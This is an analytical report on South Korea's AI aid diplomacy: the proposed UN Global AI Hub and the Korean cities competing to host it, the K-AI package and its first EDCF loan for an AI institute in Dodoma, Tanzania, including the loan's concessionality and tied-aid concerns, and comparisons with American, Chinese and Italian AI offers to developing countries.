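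Koo signed a letter with Sidi Ould Tah, president of the African Development Bank, less than two weeks before leaving office. The hub would bring together governments, lenders, universities and companies, and would help the bank add AI to projects it already finances. The two sides will review progress over two years and may then widen the hub's role. allAfrica's *Korea, African Development Bank Sign Deal to Launch Joint Ai Hub* (2026), which carries the bank's announcement, describes the hub only as "expected" to be in South Korea.

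An older Korean fund at the same bank shows how such a hub might work. South Korea had paid $132.8 million into it by May 2026. About $50 million of that paid for technical help and project preparation, which the bank links to more than $6 billion of investment. That ratio, about $120 of investment for each dollar spent, overstates the fund's effect, because the bank and its borrowers would presumably have gone ahead with many of those projects anyway. A small AI hub could still improve such projects, as the Korean grants at the World Bank can.

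The EBRD and the Central American bank have made much less visible progress. PulseAugur's *South Korea partners with EBRD to launch AI Hub*, a machine-written summary of a single news report, describes a plan to involve Koreans more in the EBRD's infrastructure projects and to send Korean staff to the bank. This is weak evidence for a centre, and neither side seems to have published an agreement. The Central American bank took part in the May declaration but has announced no centre, sum or date.

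South Korea has one open centre, one centre with a funding agreement and one with an opening year. It also has one letter and two expressions of interest. The Asian and Inter-American banks each took about six months to move from a first document to a second. At the same pace, the African bank would reach its next agreement around March 2027.

### Whether South Korea has secured the hub

A week after the May ceremony, Asia Business Daily reported that South Korea had won the hub against six rivals: the United States, China, Japan, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India. An official told the newspaper that some rivals had offered the UN far more money, so South Korea had to win with "competence and vision". The newspaper's information came mainly from the president's office, the government and the ruling party, which had run the bid and had reason to describe it as a victory over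 stronger opponents.

The UN does not appear to have announced a contest to host the Global AI Hub, or a winner. South Korea has won such a contest before, for the headquarters of the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries deal with climate change. In October 2012 the fund's board chose Songdo, a new district of the city of Incheon, from six candidates. The fund and the government signed a headquarters agreement the following year, and the headquarters opened in December 2013. The Global AI Hub has had no comparable public decision by a body with the authority to choose a host, and no legal agreement.

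In the March letter, each of the six agencies says it is willing to keep talking. The letter does not legally oblige them to send anyone, and the South Korean government could also change its mind. An agency's head can easily sign such a letter, but a permanent office usually needs a budget that member governments accept, and those governments include all six reported rivals. The UN staff would also need an agreement with South Korea on visas, taxes and legal immunity.

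The agencies could sign the letter on the hub after only months of talks because it left out the questions that usually take years. Asia Business Daily treats the speed as a sign of success. It reports that negotiations with the UN usually take years just to settle the articles of an agreement, and that one senior UN official had reportedly never seen the agencies sign anything so fast. The comparison doesn't work, because the hub has no such articles yet.

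As far as is known, the letters do not prevent the agencies from doing similar work elsewhere, and some already do. UNDP works with Italy on an AI hub in Rome, and the ITU has run a yearly AI summit in Geneva since 2017. The UN has also started its own dialogue on AI governance.

Switzerland is the rival with the most at stake, because five of the nine organisations have their headquarters in Geneva: the ILO, the IOM, the ITU, UNHCR and WHO. The day after the signing in Geneva, Kim Min-seok spoke by telephone with the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, at Parmelin's request. Digital Watch's *South Korea seeks support for global AI hub* presents the talks as support for the project. In Diplomacy Beyond's fuller account, Kim asked for Switzerland's interest and Parmelin wanted to continue discussing the hub, which does not commit him to anything.

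By October the government was trying to recruit rivals as partners. Ryu presented the hub to ambassadors from 22 countries, including China and India. ZDNet Korea reported that the government was still working to set up an office for the hub in South Korea.

Still, some kind of hub will probably open. Nine organisations took part in the declaration, several of them represented by their heads, and abandoning the plan would embarrass both sides. South Korea has hosted international bodies for years and seems willing to pay. The hub's staff could range from a few liaison officers to several hundred specialists. If it opens in 2027, as the government intends, it will most likely be a small office in a borrowed building, because a purpose-built campus on a site chosen in February could hardly be ready that year.

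### The case for putting the agencies in one place

The government argues mainly that the agencies were each facing AI alone, short of money and competing with one another. Officials told Asia Business Daily that the organisations had no AI experts. That is an exaggeration, at least for the ITU, which helps to set technical standards for AI. But no agency can afford a large AI team of its own, and nine small teams will often duplicate each other's work.

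Suppose each of nine agencies needs a secure system for searching its own documents, and building one takes ten engineers a year. Nine separate systems would take 90 engineer-years. If a shared system took 20 engineer-years to build and each agency spent another two adapting it, the total would be 38. The agencies would save more than half the work, and they could bargain with cloud companies as one customer.

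Most of that saving comes from sharing software, and engineers in Geneva, Nairobi and Seoul can work on the same code without sharing a building. A campus helps with less predictable things, such as a chance conversation in which a WFP analyst and a WHO doctor discover that they need the same map. But it also separates the specialists from the colleagues who will use their tools. Seoul is eight hours ahead of Geneva in winter, so Geneva offices open at about the time Seoul offices close.

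Sharing data is harder to justify than sharing software. UNHCR keeps records of people who have fled their own governments, and a leak could put them or their relatives in danger. A refugee who gives a name and a fingerprint to get shelter has not agreed to let a migration or labour agency use them to train a model. Weather data, maps and crop prices are much safer to pool. The agencies could begin with those and keep personal records on their own systems, even if that made some of the hub's tools less accurate.

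The hub could also duplicate existing work. If it writes guidelines on AI in health, for example, WHO will have to decide whether they replace its own. Governments are worse off with different advice from WHO, the hub and a development bank than with one set of advice. The hub could avoid this by building shared tools and leaving rules to the agencies that already make them. But Korean officials want it to lead on global norms and standards, the role that overlaps most with existing bodies.

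### The contest among Korean cities

At least three cities want to host the campus. *인천시, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 본격화…다음달 16일 AI 협의체 출범* (김, 2026) reports that Incheon expects the science ministry to open the competition in December 2026, accept proposals in January and choose a site around February 2027. According to the latest report, from 30 November, the competition had not yet opened.

Incheon, west of Seoul, has the country's main airport and the most experience with international organisations. Fifteen have offices in its Songdo district, including the Green Climate Fund. On 30 November about 100 people, including the mayor, members of parliament and staff of international organisations, backed a joint declaration supporting the bid. The city will launch an AI council on 16 December to connect companies, universities and public bodies, and it offers its airport and port as places to test AI.

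Daejeon, about 140 kilometres south of Seoul, has a strong case if the hub is mainly a place to build and check technology. The city has KAIST and many of the government's research institutes. On 16 November it signed an agreement with 36 institutions and offered itself as a centre for verifying AI solutions, according to 헤럴드경제. UN staff would be close to engineers but farther from embassies and the airport.

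Goyang, north-west of Seoul, is relying on transport and public enthusiasm. It has a large convention centre, and a fast train reaches Seoul Station in 16 minutes. *‘글로벌 AI 허브’ 고양 유치 ‘10만 시민 서명운동’ 목표 달성 눈앞* (박, 2026) reports that the city had collected 69,435 signatures by 17 November towards a target of 100,000, equal to about 7 percent of its population of roughly a million. The signatures show that residents would welcome the hub, but not whether WHO staff could work well there.

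Goyang also advertises the National Cancer Center's data on 4.96 million people. The data is valuable for research, but most of it presumably comes from South Korean patients in well-equipped hospitals. A model trained on it could fail abroad, as the British COVID-19 model did in Viet Nam.

Incheon seems the best site for a hub that links UN agencies with development banks, because the World Bank's centre is already there. The World Bank (2025) announced the centre's launch from Seoul, but Digital Today places the centre in Songdo, Incheon. If Daejeon were chosen, the World Bank's staff would have to move or travel. The location of the Inter-American bank's hub is unclear, because the bank's announcement places it in Seoul in one line and only in South Korea in another. Lee's plan to bring the banks' centres together may mean only that they share a country and meet regularly.

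The order of decisions is a bigger problem than the choice of city. In May, the government was looking for a site while still negotiating how many people the agencies would send. A city can use existing flats and schools for 30 foreign families but has to build more for 1,000. Before the ministry scores the proposals, it could ask each agency how many staff it would pay for and where they would be willing to live.

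## The K-AI package and the first loan, to Tanzania

The Global AI Hub still needs a site, but the K-AI package, another of the means finance minister Lee named in October, already has its first project. In early November 2026 the Export-Import Bank of Korea signed an agreement to lend Tanzania about $170 million for a training institute in Dodoma, the capital. The institute is also the first AI project of the Economic Development Cooperation Fund (EDCF). The loan is probably very cheap, and the government openly says it is also meant to help Korean AI companies enter African markets.

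### What the package contains

Koo Yun-cheol, Lee's predecessor, presented the package to a meeting of ministers on 20 July 2026. The EDCF already finances infrastructure such as hospitals and waterworks. Jung (2026, *Koo Yun-cheol*) reports that the package adds AI software, AI data centres and renewable power plants. A city that borrows for a water system, for example, could also get software that detects leaks, computers to run it and solar panels to power them.

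Bundling suits countries that are short of electricity or computing power, but it makes prices harder to judge. A finance ministry can compare quotes for solar panels quite easily, but it is harder to compare packages when one price covers panels, computers, software and five years of support.

Koo said the package would "create future demand for AI" and help Korean companies and technologies expand abroad. 서울신문's *정부 “대미 통상관계 안정적 관리…개도국 성장 지원 ‘K-AI 패키지’ 추진* (2026) also describes a policy that pursues both developing countries' growth and Korean AI firms' expansion. *정부, 개도국에 'AI 통째 수출'…유상 ODA에 K-AI 패키지 얹는다* (오, 2026) describes the package in its headline as "exporting AI whole."

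The government offered the package to African ministers on 9 September at the Korea-Africa Economic Cooperation conference in Seoul. *정부, 아프리카에 'K-AI 패키지' 제안…AI·인프라 통합 지원* (김, 2026) describes the offer as a new model for economic cooperation with the continent. About 800 people attended, including representatives of 45 African countries. Koo set out three priorities: AI infrastructure, AI tools for productive sectors such as farming, and digital skills. He also announced a "K-AI Cloud Voucher", which would give African start-ups access to cloud computing, and signed the letter for the African Development Bank's planned AI centre in South Korea.

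The African speakers welcomed the money but wanted more than a finished product. Sidi Ould Tah, the African Development Bank's president, said that "Africa must not simply consume imported technologies" but must be able to build, govern and adapt its own, according to allAfrica's *KOAFEC 2026* (2026). He noted that the continent has less than 2 percent of the world's data centre capacity. Milagrosa Obono Angüe, a deputy minister from Equatorial Guinea, said that 80 percent of Africa's data is held abroad and that Africa pays dearly for this. A Korean-built data centre in Africa would help keep data on the continent, but it would do less to reduce dependence on imported technology unless African engineers learned to run it and could put other companies' models on it.

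### Who chooses the projects

Koo told the ministers that South Korea would help countries develop AI "in line with their own priorities", and that they could also work with other partners. In July he had told his colleagues that the government had prepared "project menus" based on Korean technologies and components. The menus cover seven sectors in which South Korea considers itself strong, including water, health care and culture.

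The two statements are compatible. A government can pick the project it wants most, but only from a menu that Korean officials set. If a country's most urgent need is something Korean firms don't make, such as speech software for a language with few written texts, it may have to ask another donor. But a small ministry with no AI staff may find a list of workable projects more useful than a blank form.

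Many projects begin with advice from South Korea's Knowledge Sharing Program (KSP), which the finance ministry funds. The program sends experts to help other governments with policy, usually for a year at a time. The experts typically study a problem with the partner's officials and recommend a law, an institution or a computer system. If carrying out the recommendation requires money, the partner government can ask for an EDCF loan. The Export-Import Bank then examines the project, the finance ministry approves it, and the bank signs an agreement with the borrower. The borrower chooses contractors only after the agreement is signed, and they are paid from the loan as the work proceeds.

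Kenya has been through much of this process with Konza Technopolis, a new technology city outside Nairobi. *재경부, ‘모두를 위한 AI’ 국제협력 4대 과제 제시* (김, 2026) reports that the project combined KSP advice with another Korean partnership programme and EDCF finance. Uzbekistan used a longer version of the programme to create a regulatory sandbox, which lets financial companies test new services under relaxed rules. That advice was useful even if Uzbekistan never bought a Korean system.

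Under its first three-year plan for KSP, the Korea Development Institute, a state think tank, plans to design projects in AI, supply chains, green technology and culture, and link them more firmly to EDCF loans, development banks and private investment. This should help more good studies lead to actual projects. It also gives the advisers a reason to prefer recommendations that end in a loan, even when a change in the law or a free, open model would be better.

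Korean companies can also start the process. In September, 65 firms from a KSP scheme for private proposals held 74 meetings with officials from 15 embassies in Seoul. They discussed turning the firms' ideas into further KSP studies or EDCF projects that matched the countries' needs. At the Africa conference, the government arranged one-to-one talks for 22 Korean firms, 서울신문 reported. *Korea Eximbank steps up financial diplomacy with 10 African nations* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Export-Import Bank's head, Hwang Ki-yeon, met officials from ten African countries and that the bank held an investment briefing for companies.

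A company may well spot a useful project that neither government has thought of. The danger is that the company selling the project also defines the problem, and that both governments will have praised the plan before an independent expert sees it.

### The money behind the package

The EDCF's new strategy, which the Export-Import Bank and the finance ministry presented on 10 June 2026, provides for 9 trillion won in new loans from 2026 to 2028. That is $5.91 billion (헤럴드경제, *9 trillion won ($5.91 billion) to be committed over three years*). The priorities are AI, supply chains for critical minerals, and Korean culture. The 9 trillion won is the fund's target for new loans of every kind, although the headline of *수출입은행, EDCF 혁신전략 발표···투명성 높이고 AI·공급망에 9조원 집중* (문, 2026) suggests that it will all go to AI and supply chains. The government does not appear to have published a separate figure for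 AI. The Tanzanian loan would use about 3 percent of the total.

AI has become a priority in a shrinking programme. The previous plan, for 2025 to 2027, aimed for 14.1 trillion won, or 4.7 trillion a year. The new plan averages 3 trillion a year, more than a third less. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Approve 9 Trillion Won in EDCF by 2028* explains that the government wants to approve fewer projects and complete more of them. If AI projects receive more under this plan, other borrowers are likely to receive less for roads, hospitals or water.

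South Korea's total aid budget is nevertheless growing. In July the government proposed 6.3 trillion won ($4.6 billion) for 2027, up 871.2 billion won, or about 16 percent. The Korea Times' *Korea proposes 2027 ODA budget at $4.6 billion* (2026) lists AI, health care and culture as the strategic fields. The plan includes help with AI laws, and internships linked to master's and doctoral courses. The National Assembly still had to approve the budget. Aid spending can rise while new EDCF approvals fall, because the budget also covers grants and payments on loans from earlier years.

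Spending the money well may be harder than finding it. *데이터 센터, 독파모 그리고 ODA* (김, 2026), a column by former member of parliament Kim Kyung-jin, reports that 37 Korean agencies were running more than 1,700 aid projects in 2026. The foreign ministry's share had fallen by 22 percent, to about 2.2 trillion won. A country could receive an AI course from one agency, a data centre from another and software from a third, and find that they don't fit together. The K-AI package could prevent some of these mismatches if one office actually coordinates it.

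### The institute in Dodoma

Tanzania wanted the institute before the K-AI package existed. Its ICT ministry hired the University of Dar es Salaam to assess plans for a Digital Technology Institute between September 2022 and January 2023, as the university's *Provision of Consultancy Service to Conduct an Assessment* records. Nape Nnauye, then ICT minister, visited Pangyo Techno Valley, a technology district south of Seoul, and said he wanted something similar in Dodoma. South Korea was willing to lend money for it, according to The Exchange's *Tanzania, Korea ink USD 2.5bn trade pact, cooperation MoU*.

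President Samia Suluhu Hassan's 2024 visit to South Korea made the college part of a $2.5 billion Korean commitment. Tanzania had been working on the idea for more than three years when the two sides began to discuss approval in April 2026. South Korea's finance ministry approved the loan on 23 August, as MLex's *South Korea approves aid loan for $170m Tanzania AI project* (2026) reported the next day.

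Accounts of the signing differ slightly on the date and the sum. 박 (2026), in *수은, EDCF 첫 AI 사업 추진…탄자니아에 1.7억달러 지원*, gives 4 November and $170 million. Lameck (2026), in *Tanzania moves to establish DTI College to advance digital technology profession*, gives 3 November and $167.4 million. The $170 million is probably $167.4 million rounded up.

Daily News' *Dodoma to host digital technology institute* puts the project's total cost at $194.13 million and the loan request at $167.36 million, which would leave Tanzania to pay the other $26.8 million, or 14 percent. At the signing, Natu El-Maamry Mwamba, the treasury's permanent secretary, promised that the government would provide its share.

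The institute will have four departments, for AI, robotics, data analysis and the internet of things (machines and sensors that exchange data over a network). It will also have AI laboratories and a computing facility where students can train models, with AI processors, high-speed memory and a fast network. The Korean side particularly emphasizes physical AI, systems that perceive their surroundings and act through robots or other machines.

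Much of the teaching will also rely on Korean technology, including an online system for managing courses and assessment and a cloud system for sharing the curriculum in real time. These systems may tie the institute to its suppliers more than the buildings do, because a college can hire another builder more easily than it can move every course and student record to new software.

Tanzania has acquired 1,619,000 square metres of land for the campus at Nala in Dodoma. According to the Korean account, the project site covers 35,000 square metres, about 2 percent of that land, so the loan probably pays for only a first group of buildings.

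The Tanzanian government wants to build the large AI data centre near the institute, along with an "AI cluster", and attract companies to both, but the loan does not appear to cover either. European lenders have a separate project in the area. *Dodoma/Iringa Tier III Data Centre*, a project listing for European companies, gives a figure of €90.7 million, with procurement from the second quarter of 2027 and work until 2031. The listing does not connect that data centre with the institute. If both data centres were built, Tanzania would need enough customers and power to support them.

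The first K-AI package is mainly a college. It includes training and computing, but apparently no power plant or data centre and no AI tool for farms or clinics, so it is a poor test of the bundle Koo described. It may be a better use of money, though, because Tanzania will need people who can test, repair and reject AI systems whichever country supplies them.

It is less certain that Tanzania needs four departments of this kind. South Korea's large manufacturing industry gives it good reason to train robotics engineers, but Tanzania has far fewer factories, and many of its employers may get more from people who can clean up records, maintain networks or adapt an existing model to Swahili. Neither account of the signing gives the number of students, the fees or an opening date, so it is unclear whether the institute will serve a few hundred specialists or several thousand technicians.

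Nobody has reported that construction has begun. Tanzania's finance minister, Khamis Mussa Omar, said in September that he expected the college to be the first of the projects from the 2024 visit to start, but he complained that some Korean-financed projects had taken years to start. Daily News' *TZ, Korea fasttrack development projects* (2026) reports that the two countries were still discussing Binguni Hospital in Zanzibar, which was already on the list for an earlier $1 billion Korean loan, according to TanzaniaInvest's *South Korea Agrees USD 1 Billion Loan to Tanzania*. A similar delay would be worse for the college, because a plan for AI computers is out of date after five years, unlike a hospital design.

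### How cheap the loan is

The usual measure is the grant element, the share of a loan that amounts to a gift:

**Grant element = 1 − (present value of repayments ÷ amount lent)**

The present value is what the repayments are worth today. The grant element is zero if that value equals the sum lent, and 100 percent if nothing has to be repaid.

The OECD sets the discount rate according to the borrower's group. It uses 9 percent for all countries on the UN's list of least developed countries, including Tanzania. Otherwise, Tanzania's rate would normally be 7 percent, because the World Bank classes it as a lower-middle-income country.

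Neither government appears to have published the loan's interest rate or repayment period. The EDCF currently charges 0.01 to 2.5 percent, and its loans to the poorest countries have often been at the bottom of that range, with up to 40 years to repay. As an illustration, suppose Tanzania pays 0.01 percent interest, repays nothing for ten years, and then returns the $170 million in 30 equal yearly instalments.

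Interest would cost $17,000 a year for the first ten years and about $430,000 over the full 40. The principal would be repaid in 30 annual instalments of $5.67 million, from year 11 to year 40. Discounted at 9 percent a year, the first instalment is worth $2.2 million today and the last only $180,000. All the instalments together are worth $24.6 million today, and the interest adds about $0.2 million. The grant element is therefore 1 − (24.8 ÷ 170), or 85 percent, so South Korea could count about $145 million as aid.

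The result depends heavily on the interest rate and the discount rate. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank use a discount rate of 5 percent to judge whether a loan to a poor country is concessional, and they normally require a grant element of at least 35 percent.

| Interest rate | Yearly interest in the first ten years | Grant element at 9% | Grant element at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
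| 0.01% | $17,000 | 85% | 68% |
| 1% | $1.7 million | 76% | 55% |
| 2.5% | $4.25 million | 62% | 34% |

On any of these terms the loan is far cheaper than a commercial one. A government that borrowed $170 million from investors at 9 percent would pay $15.3 million a year in interest alone. But using the 9 percent rate to value the loan overstates what it costs South Korea. If South Korea can borrow at 3 percent, the loan at 0.01 percent costs its taxpayers about $87 million in today's money, well below the $145 million it could report as aid.

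Later borrowers may get less generous terms. South Korea plans to raise EDCF rates towards those of other donors so that the fund needs less new money from the budget. A rise from 0.01 to 1 percent would add roughly $1.7 million a year to the cost of a loan like Tanzania's in its early years. Most governments could afford that, but the increase would come as South Korea is asking them to borrow for AI, which has a less certain return than a water main.

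### The objection to tied aid

A cheap loan can still be a bad deal if the borrower has to buy from the lender's companies. The announcements don't give the bidding rules, so it is not certain that Tanzania's loan is formally tied in this way. Fully open bidding would be surprising, though, because the Export-Import Bank intends to use Korean AI technology and teaching systems and wants the project to help Korean firms enter Africa's infrastructure market. Its senior executive director, Lee Dong-hoon, called the project a first step in letting "Korean-style AI technology" take root in Africa.

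The fund's plan for 2026 to 2028 makes the commercial aim even clearer. The government intends to cancel approved projects that have long been stalled in the borrowing country or in which Korean companies have lost the chance to take part. A water or school project can be just as useful to local people after losing its Korean bidder.

Tying usually raises prices because it limits competition. Catrinus Jepma's *The Tying of Aid* (1991), a study for the OECD, put the extra cost at 15 to 30 percent. That evidence is old and comes mostly from ordinary goods and construction. The effect on AI systems could be larger, because suppliers design each one for the customer and there is no standard price for comparison. It could also be smaller, if several Korean companies compete hard for the contract.

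If prices are 20 percent higher, Tanzania's $170 million would buy what $142 million could buy in open competition, a loss of about $28 million. That is slightly more than Tanzania's own contribution to the institute and about a fifth of the benefit from the cheap terms. Tanzania would still be much better off than if it had borrowed commercially, but the real alternative is the same cheap loan with open bidding, which South Korea could offer.

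Since 2001, the OECD has recommended that donors untie most aid to the least developed countries, including Tanzania. The recommendation is not legally binding and excludes some aid, such as stand-alone technical assistance. A separate OECD agreement on export credits requires tied aid to these countries to have a concessionality level of at least 50 percent, calculated with a market-based discount rate. The rule is meant to stop governments from using small subsidies to win contracts for their exporters. A loan at 0.01 percent interest would very probably meet the 50 percent minimum, but one at 2.5 percent might not.

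South Korea has long tied a larger share of its aid than most OECD donors, and OECD reviewers have repeatedly urged it to untie more. Its institutions make this difficult because the Export-Import Bank, which exists mainly to finance Korean exports, also manages the fund that selects foreign projects for cheap loans. The government's aid coordinators have also met the software industry's association to discuss linking aid to Korean AI companies' growth abroad, as Hwang reported for Digital Today.

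Defenders of tying argue that taxpayers are more willing to fund aid that also creates work at home. They may be right, and an untied budget half the size would probably do less good. But a Korean company that offers the best system at the best price would win an open tender anyway, so tying helps the companies that would otherwise have lost.

### Debt and running costs

The loan is too small to cause Tanzania a debt crisis, at about 0.2 percent of the country's annual output. In recent years the IMF and the World Bank have judged Tanzania's risk of debt distress moderate, and its public debt is roughly half of annual output.

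The wider Korean commitment matters more. If Tanzania borrowed the whole $2.5 billion on the terms in the illustration, it would owe about $83 million a year from the late 2030s. It would also owe money on earlier Korean loans, such as a $300 million loan that TanzaniaInvest's *South Korea Agree USD 300 Million Loan to Tanzania* dates to December 2020. These sums are manageable if the projects raise incomes or tax revenue. Low interest doesn't help much if a project earns nothing, because Tanzania must still repay the principal.

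A 40-year loan also suits the institute's classrooms, which can last 40 years, better than its AI processors, which are usually out of date after about five. On the illustrative terms, Tanzania would replace the processors twice before paying the first instalment on the originals, which it would finish paying for in 2066.

If $20 million of the loan were spent on computers that last five years, replacing them would cost an average of $4 million a year. A computing facility that drew one megawatt around the clock would use 8.76 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $880,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The institute must also pay teachers who could earn more at a company or abroad. Together these costs could easily exceed the loan instalments, and they would start ten years before the instalments do.

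Tanzania could reduce the facility's costs by renting computing power for the largest jobs and teaching on smaller machines, which would be enough for most students. It could also charge companies to use the facility at night. Both options are easier if the design is not yet final.

### The case for the loan

Kim Kyung-jin, the former member of parliament, suggests in his column that South Korea build data centres in developing countries and install Korean AI models in them. He argues that the countries could use the models to forecast disasters, improve farming and manage land, while Korean firms would gain experience building and running the centres. He prefers projects that leave the partner country more capable over those that end when construction is finished.

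Commercial motives have a reasonable defence, since a company that hopes for more work in Africa has a reason to make the first project succeed, whereas a donor with no further interest may leave. 헤럴드경제's *Eximbank President Hwang Ki-yeon presents EDCF innovation strategy* reports that the Export-Import Bank also wants smaller Korean firms to share in the work, which could increase competition and lower prices. The bank's new agreement with the African Development Bank, the first full revision since 2005, should lead to more joint lending in AI, minerals and green energy. *Korea Eximbank expands Africa financing in AI, critical minerals* (Choi, 2026) reports that it should also bring Korean companies more large projects. The African Development Bank may press for wider bidding when the two banks lend together.

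Even if both countries benefit, how they divide the gains depends on how much profit the Korean firms earn. Both countries do well if the firms earn a normal profit on a college that Tanzania needed. But if the profit is unusually high because nobody else could bid, Tanzania is repaying a loan that partly subsidised a Korean company.

Borrower demand is a stronger defence in this case. Tanzanian officials commissioned the early assessment, found the land and asked for the loan, all before Koo announced his menus, so it is hard to argue that South Korea pushed the institute on an unwilling country. But asking for a college does not mean Tanzania wanted every Korean component in it. The request is also weak evidence of demand for the next loans, which will start from the menus.

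In February 2026 Kim Min-seok, then prime minister, said the government would disclose more about its aid because the public had been watching the many issues with aid under the previous administration, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prime Minister Kim* (2026). The June strategy turned this promise into rules for the EDCF. The fund will publish key information at every stage from the first proposal to the final evaluation, name the officials responsible, keep a history of each project, and list the projects it cancels. More outside experts will take part in reviews. Asia Business Daily's *Eximbank to Overhaul EDCF Operations* describes the change as a major overhaul.

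These rules could reduce corruption and make weak projects easier to spot, but they don't untie any aid. The first AI loan has so far been a poor example of them, since reports of the signing in both countries omit the interest rate, the repayment period and the bidding rules. The government may publish these later, but publishing them before the tender would be most useful, because Tanzanian members of parliament and rival suppliers could still object.

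Technology transfer would matter most to Ould Tah, but it depends on details that have not been publicly settled. Tanzanian teachers need the right to change the courses, and Tanzanian engineers need full control of the computers. The institute should be able to run any model on them, including Chinese, American and open ones. Its graduates would then be better at buying AI from any country. If the institute mainly trains people to operate Korean products, it will still create skilled jobs, but Tanzania will have borrowed money to train future customers for its Korean supplier.

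## What other governments offer developing countries

South Korea is one of several governments offering AI to developing countries. The US government promotes complete AI systems from American companies. China offers training and has founded an international AI organisation, while Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models. Italy and UNDP run a smaller hub in Rome that invests alongside African firms. All of them mix help with commercial or political aims, but they differ greatly in what a poor country would receive.

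### The American export programme

In 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of American AI. The department asked companies to form consortia and offer packages with five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications (Federal Register, 2026). American officials show foreign buyers a menu of the chosen packages. A health ministry could buy everything from the data centre to the software in its clinics, or only some of the layers.

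The rules favour American suppliers and exclude Chinese ones. The department presumes a package has enough American hardware if at least 51 percent of the hardware's value comes from US manufacturing. Americans must normally own at least 51 percent of the company behind the AI model. A consortium may also use a foreign open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, if an American company installs and supports it. But the model can't come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. The ban extends to subcontractors and local partners, so a Kenyan installer with a Chinese majority owner could not take part.

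The United States offers export promotion. American diplomats promote a chosen package, which also gets faster reviews of export licences and priority when the government refers projects to federal lenders, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. The department's notice guarantees neither a licence nor finance. The buyer pays for the package, so the promotion by itself doesn't help a government that can't afford it.

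At an AI summit in India in February 2026, the White House also announced two kinds of help closer to aid. One was a new US Treasury fund at the World Bank to help countries overcome barriers to using AI. The other was the Tech Prosperity Corps, a branch of the Peace Corps whose volunteers would help public services use AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said developing countries were falling behind "at a fundamental inflection point", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The announcement does not state the fund's size.

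Peace Corps volunteers could provide the support that many AI projects lack, such as the guidance that helped teachers in Sierra Leone. But Cravens (2026), in *The Trump administration wants Peace Corps volunteers to promote AI tech companies*, objects that they would be promoting companies rather than using technology for development. The objection is strongest where a clinic needs no AI, or needs a cheaper product from elsewhere, because a volunteer sent to support American exports would find it hard to say so. South Korea's policy advisers have a similar problem when their recommendations can lead to Korean loans.

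Companies submitted 78 applications to the programme, three times the internal estimate, and officials worried that they had too few staff to carry out the work (IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026)). On 16 November the department chose 33 packages led by 19 companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce. By then it had renamed the programme "American SI Exports", with SI standing for "Super Intelligence", though the packages contain fairly ordinary business products such as Salesforce's AI agents. Selection brings government support but not an export contract (Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026)). The department does not appear to have announced a sale to a developing country under the programme.

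Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single foreign deal, offering only the layers it needs. This suits a small country better than a complete system would, but it may also draw officials towards deals already well advanced. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) had warned in June against approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. The paper is concerned with American influence, but the same warning applies to developing countries' access. Qatar, for example, is a far more attractive customer than Tanzania. A separate agreement will allow Qatar to import "tens of billions of dollars" of American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

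### China's organisation and its open models

China has put most of its diplomatic effort into the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025 and warned of an AI "monopoly". The proposal offered training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

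On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. It is outside the UN system, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. Caixin Global (2026) lists Brazil, Indonesia, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Russia and Venezuela among the founders. Ten of the 29 are African and twelve are Asian, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

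WAICO is legally further along than South Korea's Global AI Hub because it has a founding agreement, while the Hub rests on non-binding letters. But the agreement doesn't itself provide any training, and China doesn't appear to have published WAICO's budget, its membership fees or the number of people it will train. It is also unclear how voting will work, which matters to a country like Cameroon that wants a say in decisions as well as training.

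The conference that followed the signing produced an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan, which the Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) lists among the main outcomes. One of the more concrete offers was a small programme for visiting scholars from the Global South, launched by Fudan University, CGTN's *World AI Conference* reports. In 2024, China had promised to hold ten training courses and seminars on AI for developing countries by the end of 2025. Such courses are cheap and can be useful, but ten of them would reach only hundreds of officials.

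Free Chinese AI models are probably much more useful to developing countries than anything the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) has done so far. Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish models that a university in Addis Ababa can download, adapt and run without asking permission. The models are not part of an aid programme and would exist without WAICO, though they fit Beijing's case for open cooperation. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts this "open-source and development-inclusive" approach with an American one centred on export controls. The difference is less clear-cut than that, since American companies also release open models and China restricts some exports of its own.

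Running a large free model well requires a server that costs several hundred thousand dollars, and China's offer does not specify who would supply the chips or pay for them. Chinese models also tend to avoid or slant answers on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Skilled engineers can retrain open models to remove much of this, but the countries with the fewest engineers will mostly use the models without retraining them.

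### The hub in Rome

The AI Hub for Sustainable Development is much smaller than the American and Chinese efforts. Italy's industry ministry and UNDP launched it in 2025 with G7 backing, and its partners are companies from G7 countries and Africa. The hub has its own money to invest alongside African partners, according to UNDP's *South Korea Governor of Chungcheongnam-do Province visits the AI Hub* (2026), which does not give the amount.

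Its projects start with companies that already have a product. DeepLeaf, a Moroccan start-up, uses AI to check the health of crops. It has opened its model so that founders elsewhere in Africa can build tools for their own crops. UNDP reports that DeepLeaf now reaches millions of farmers, but does not say whether these are regular users or compare their harvests with those of other farmers. DeepLeaf's investors and customers presumably deserve some of the credit for its reach.

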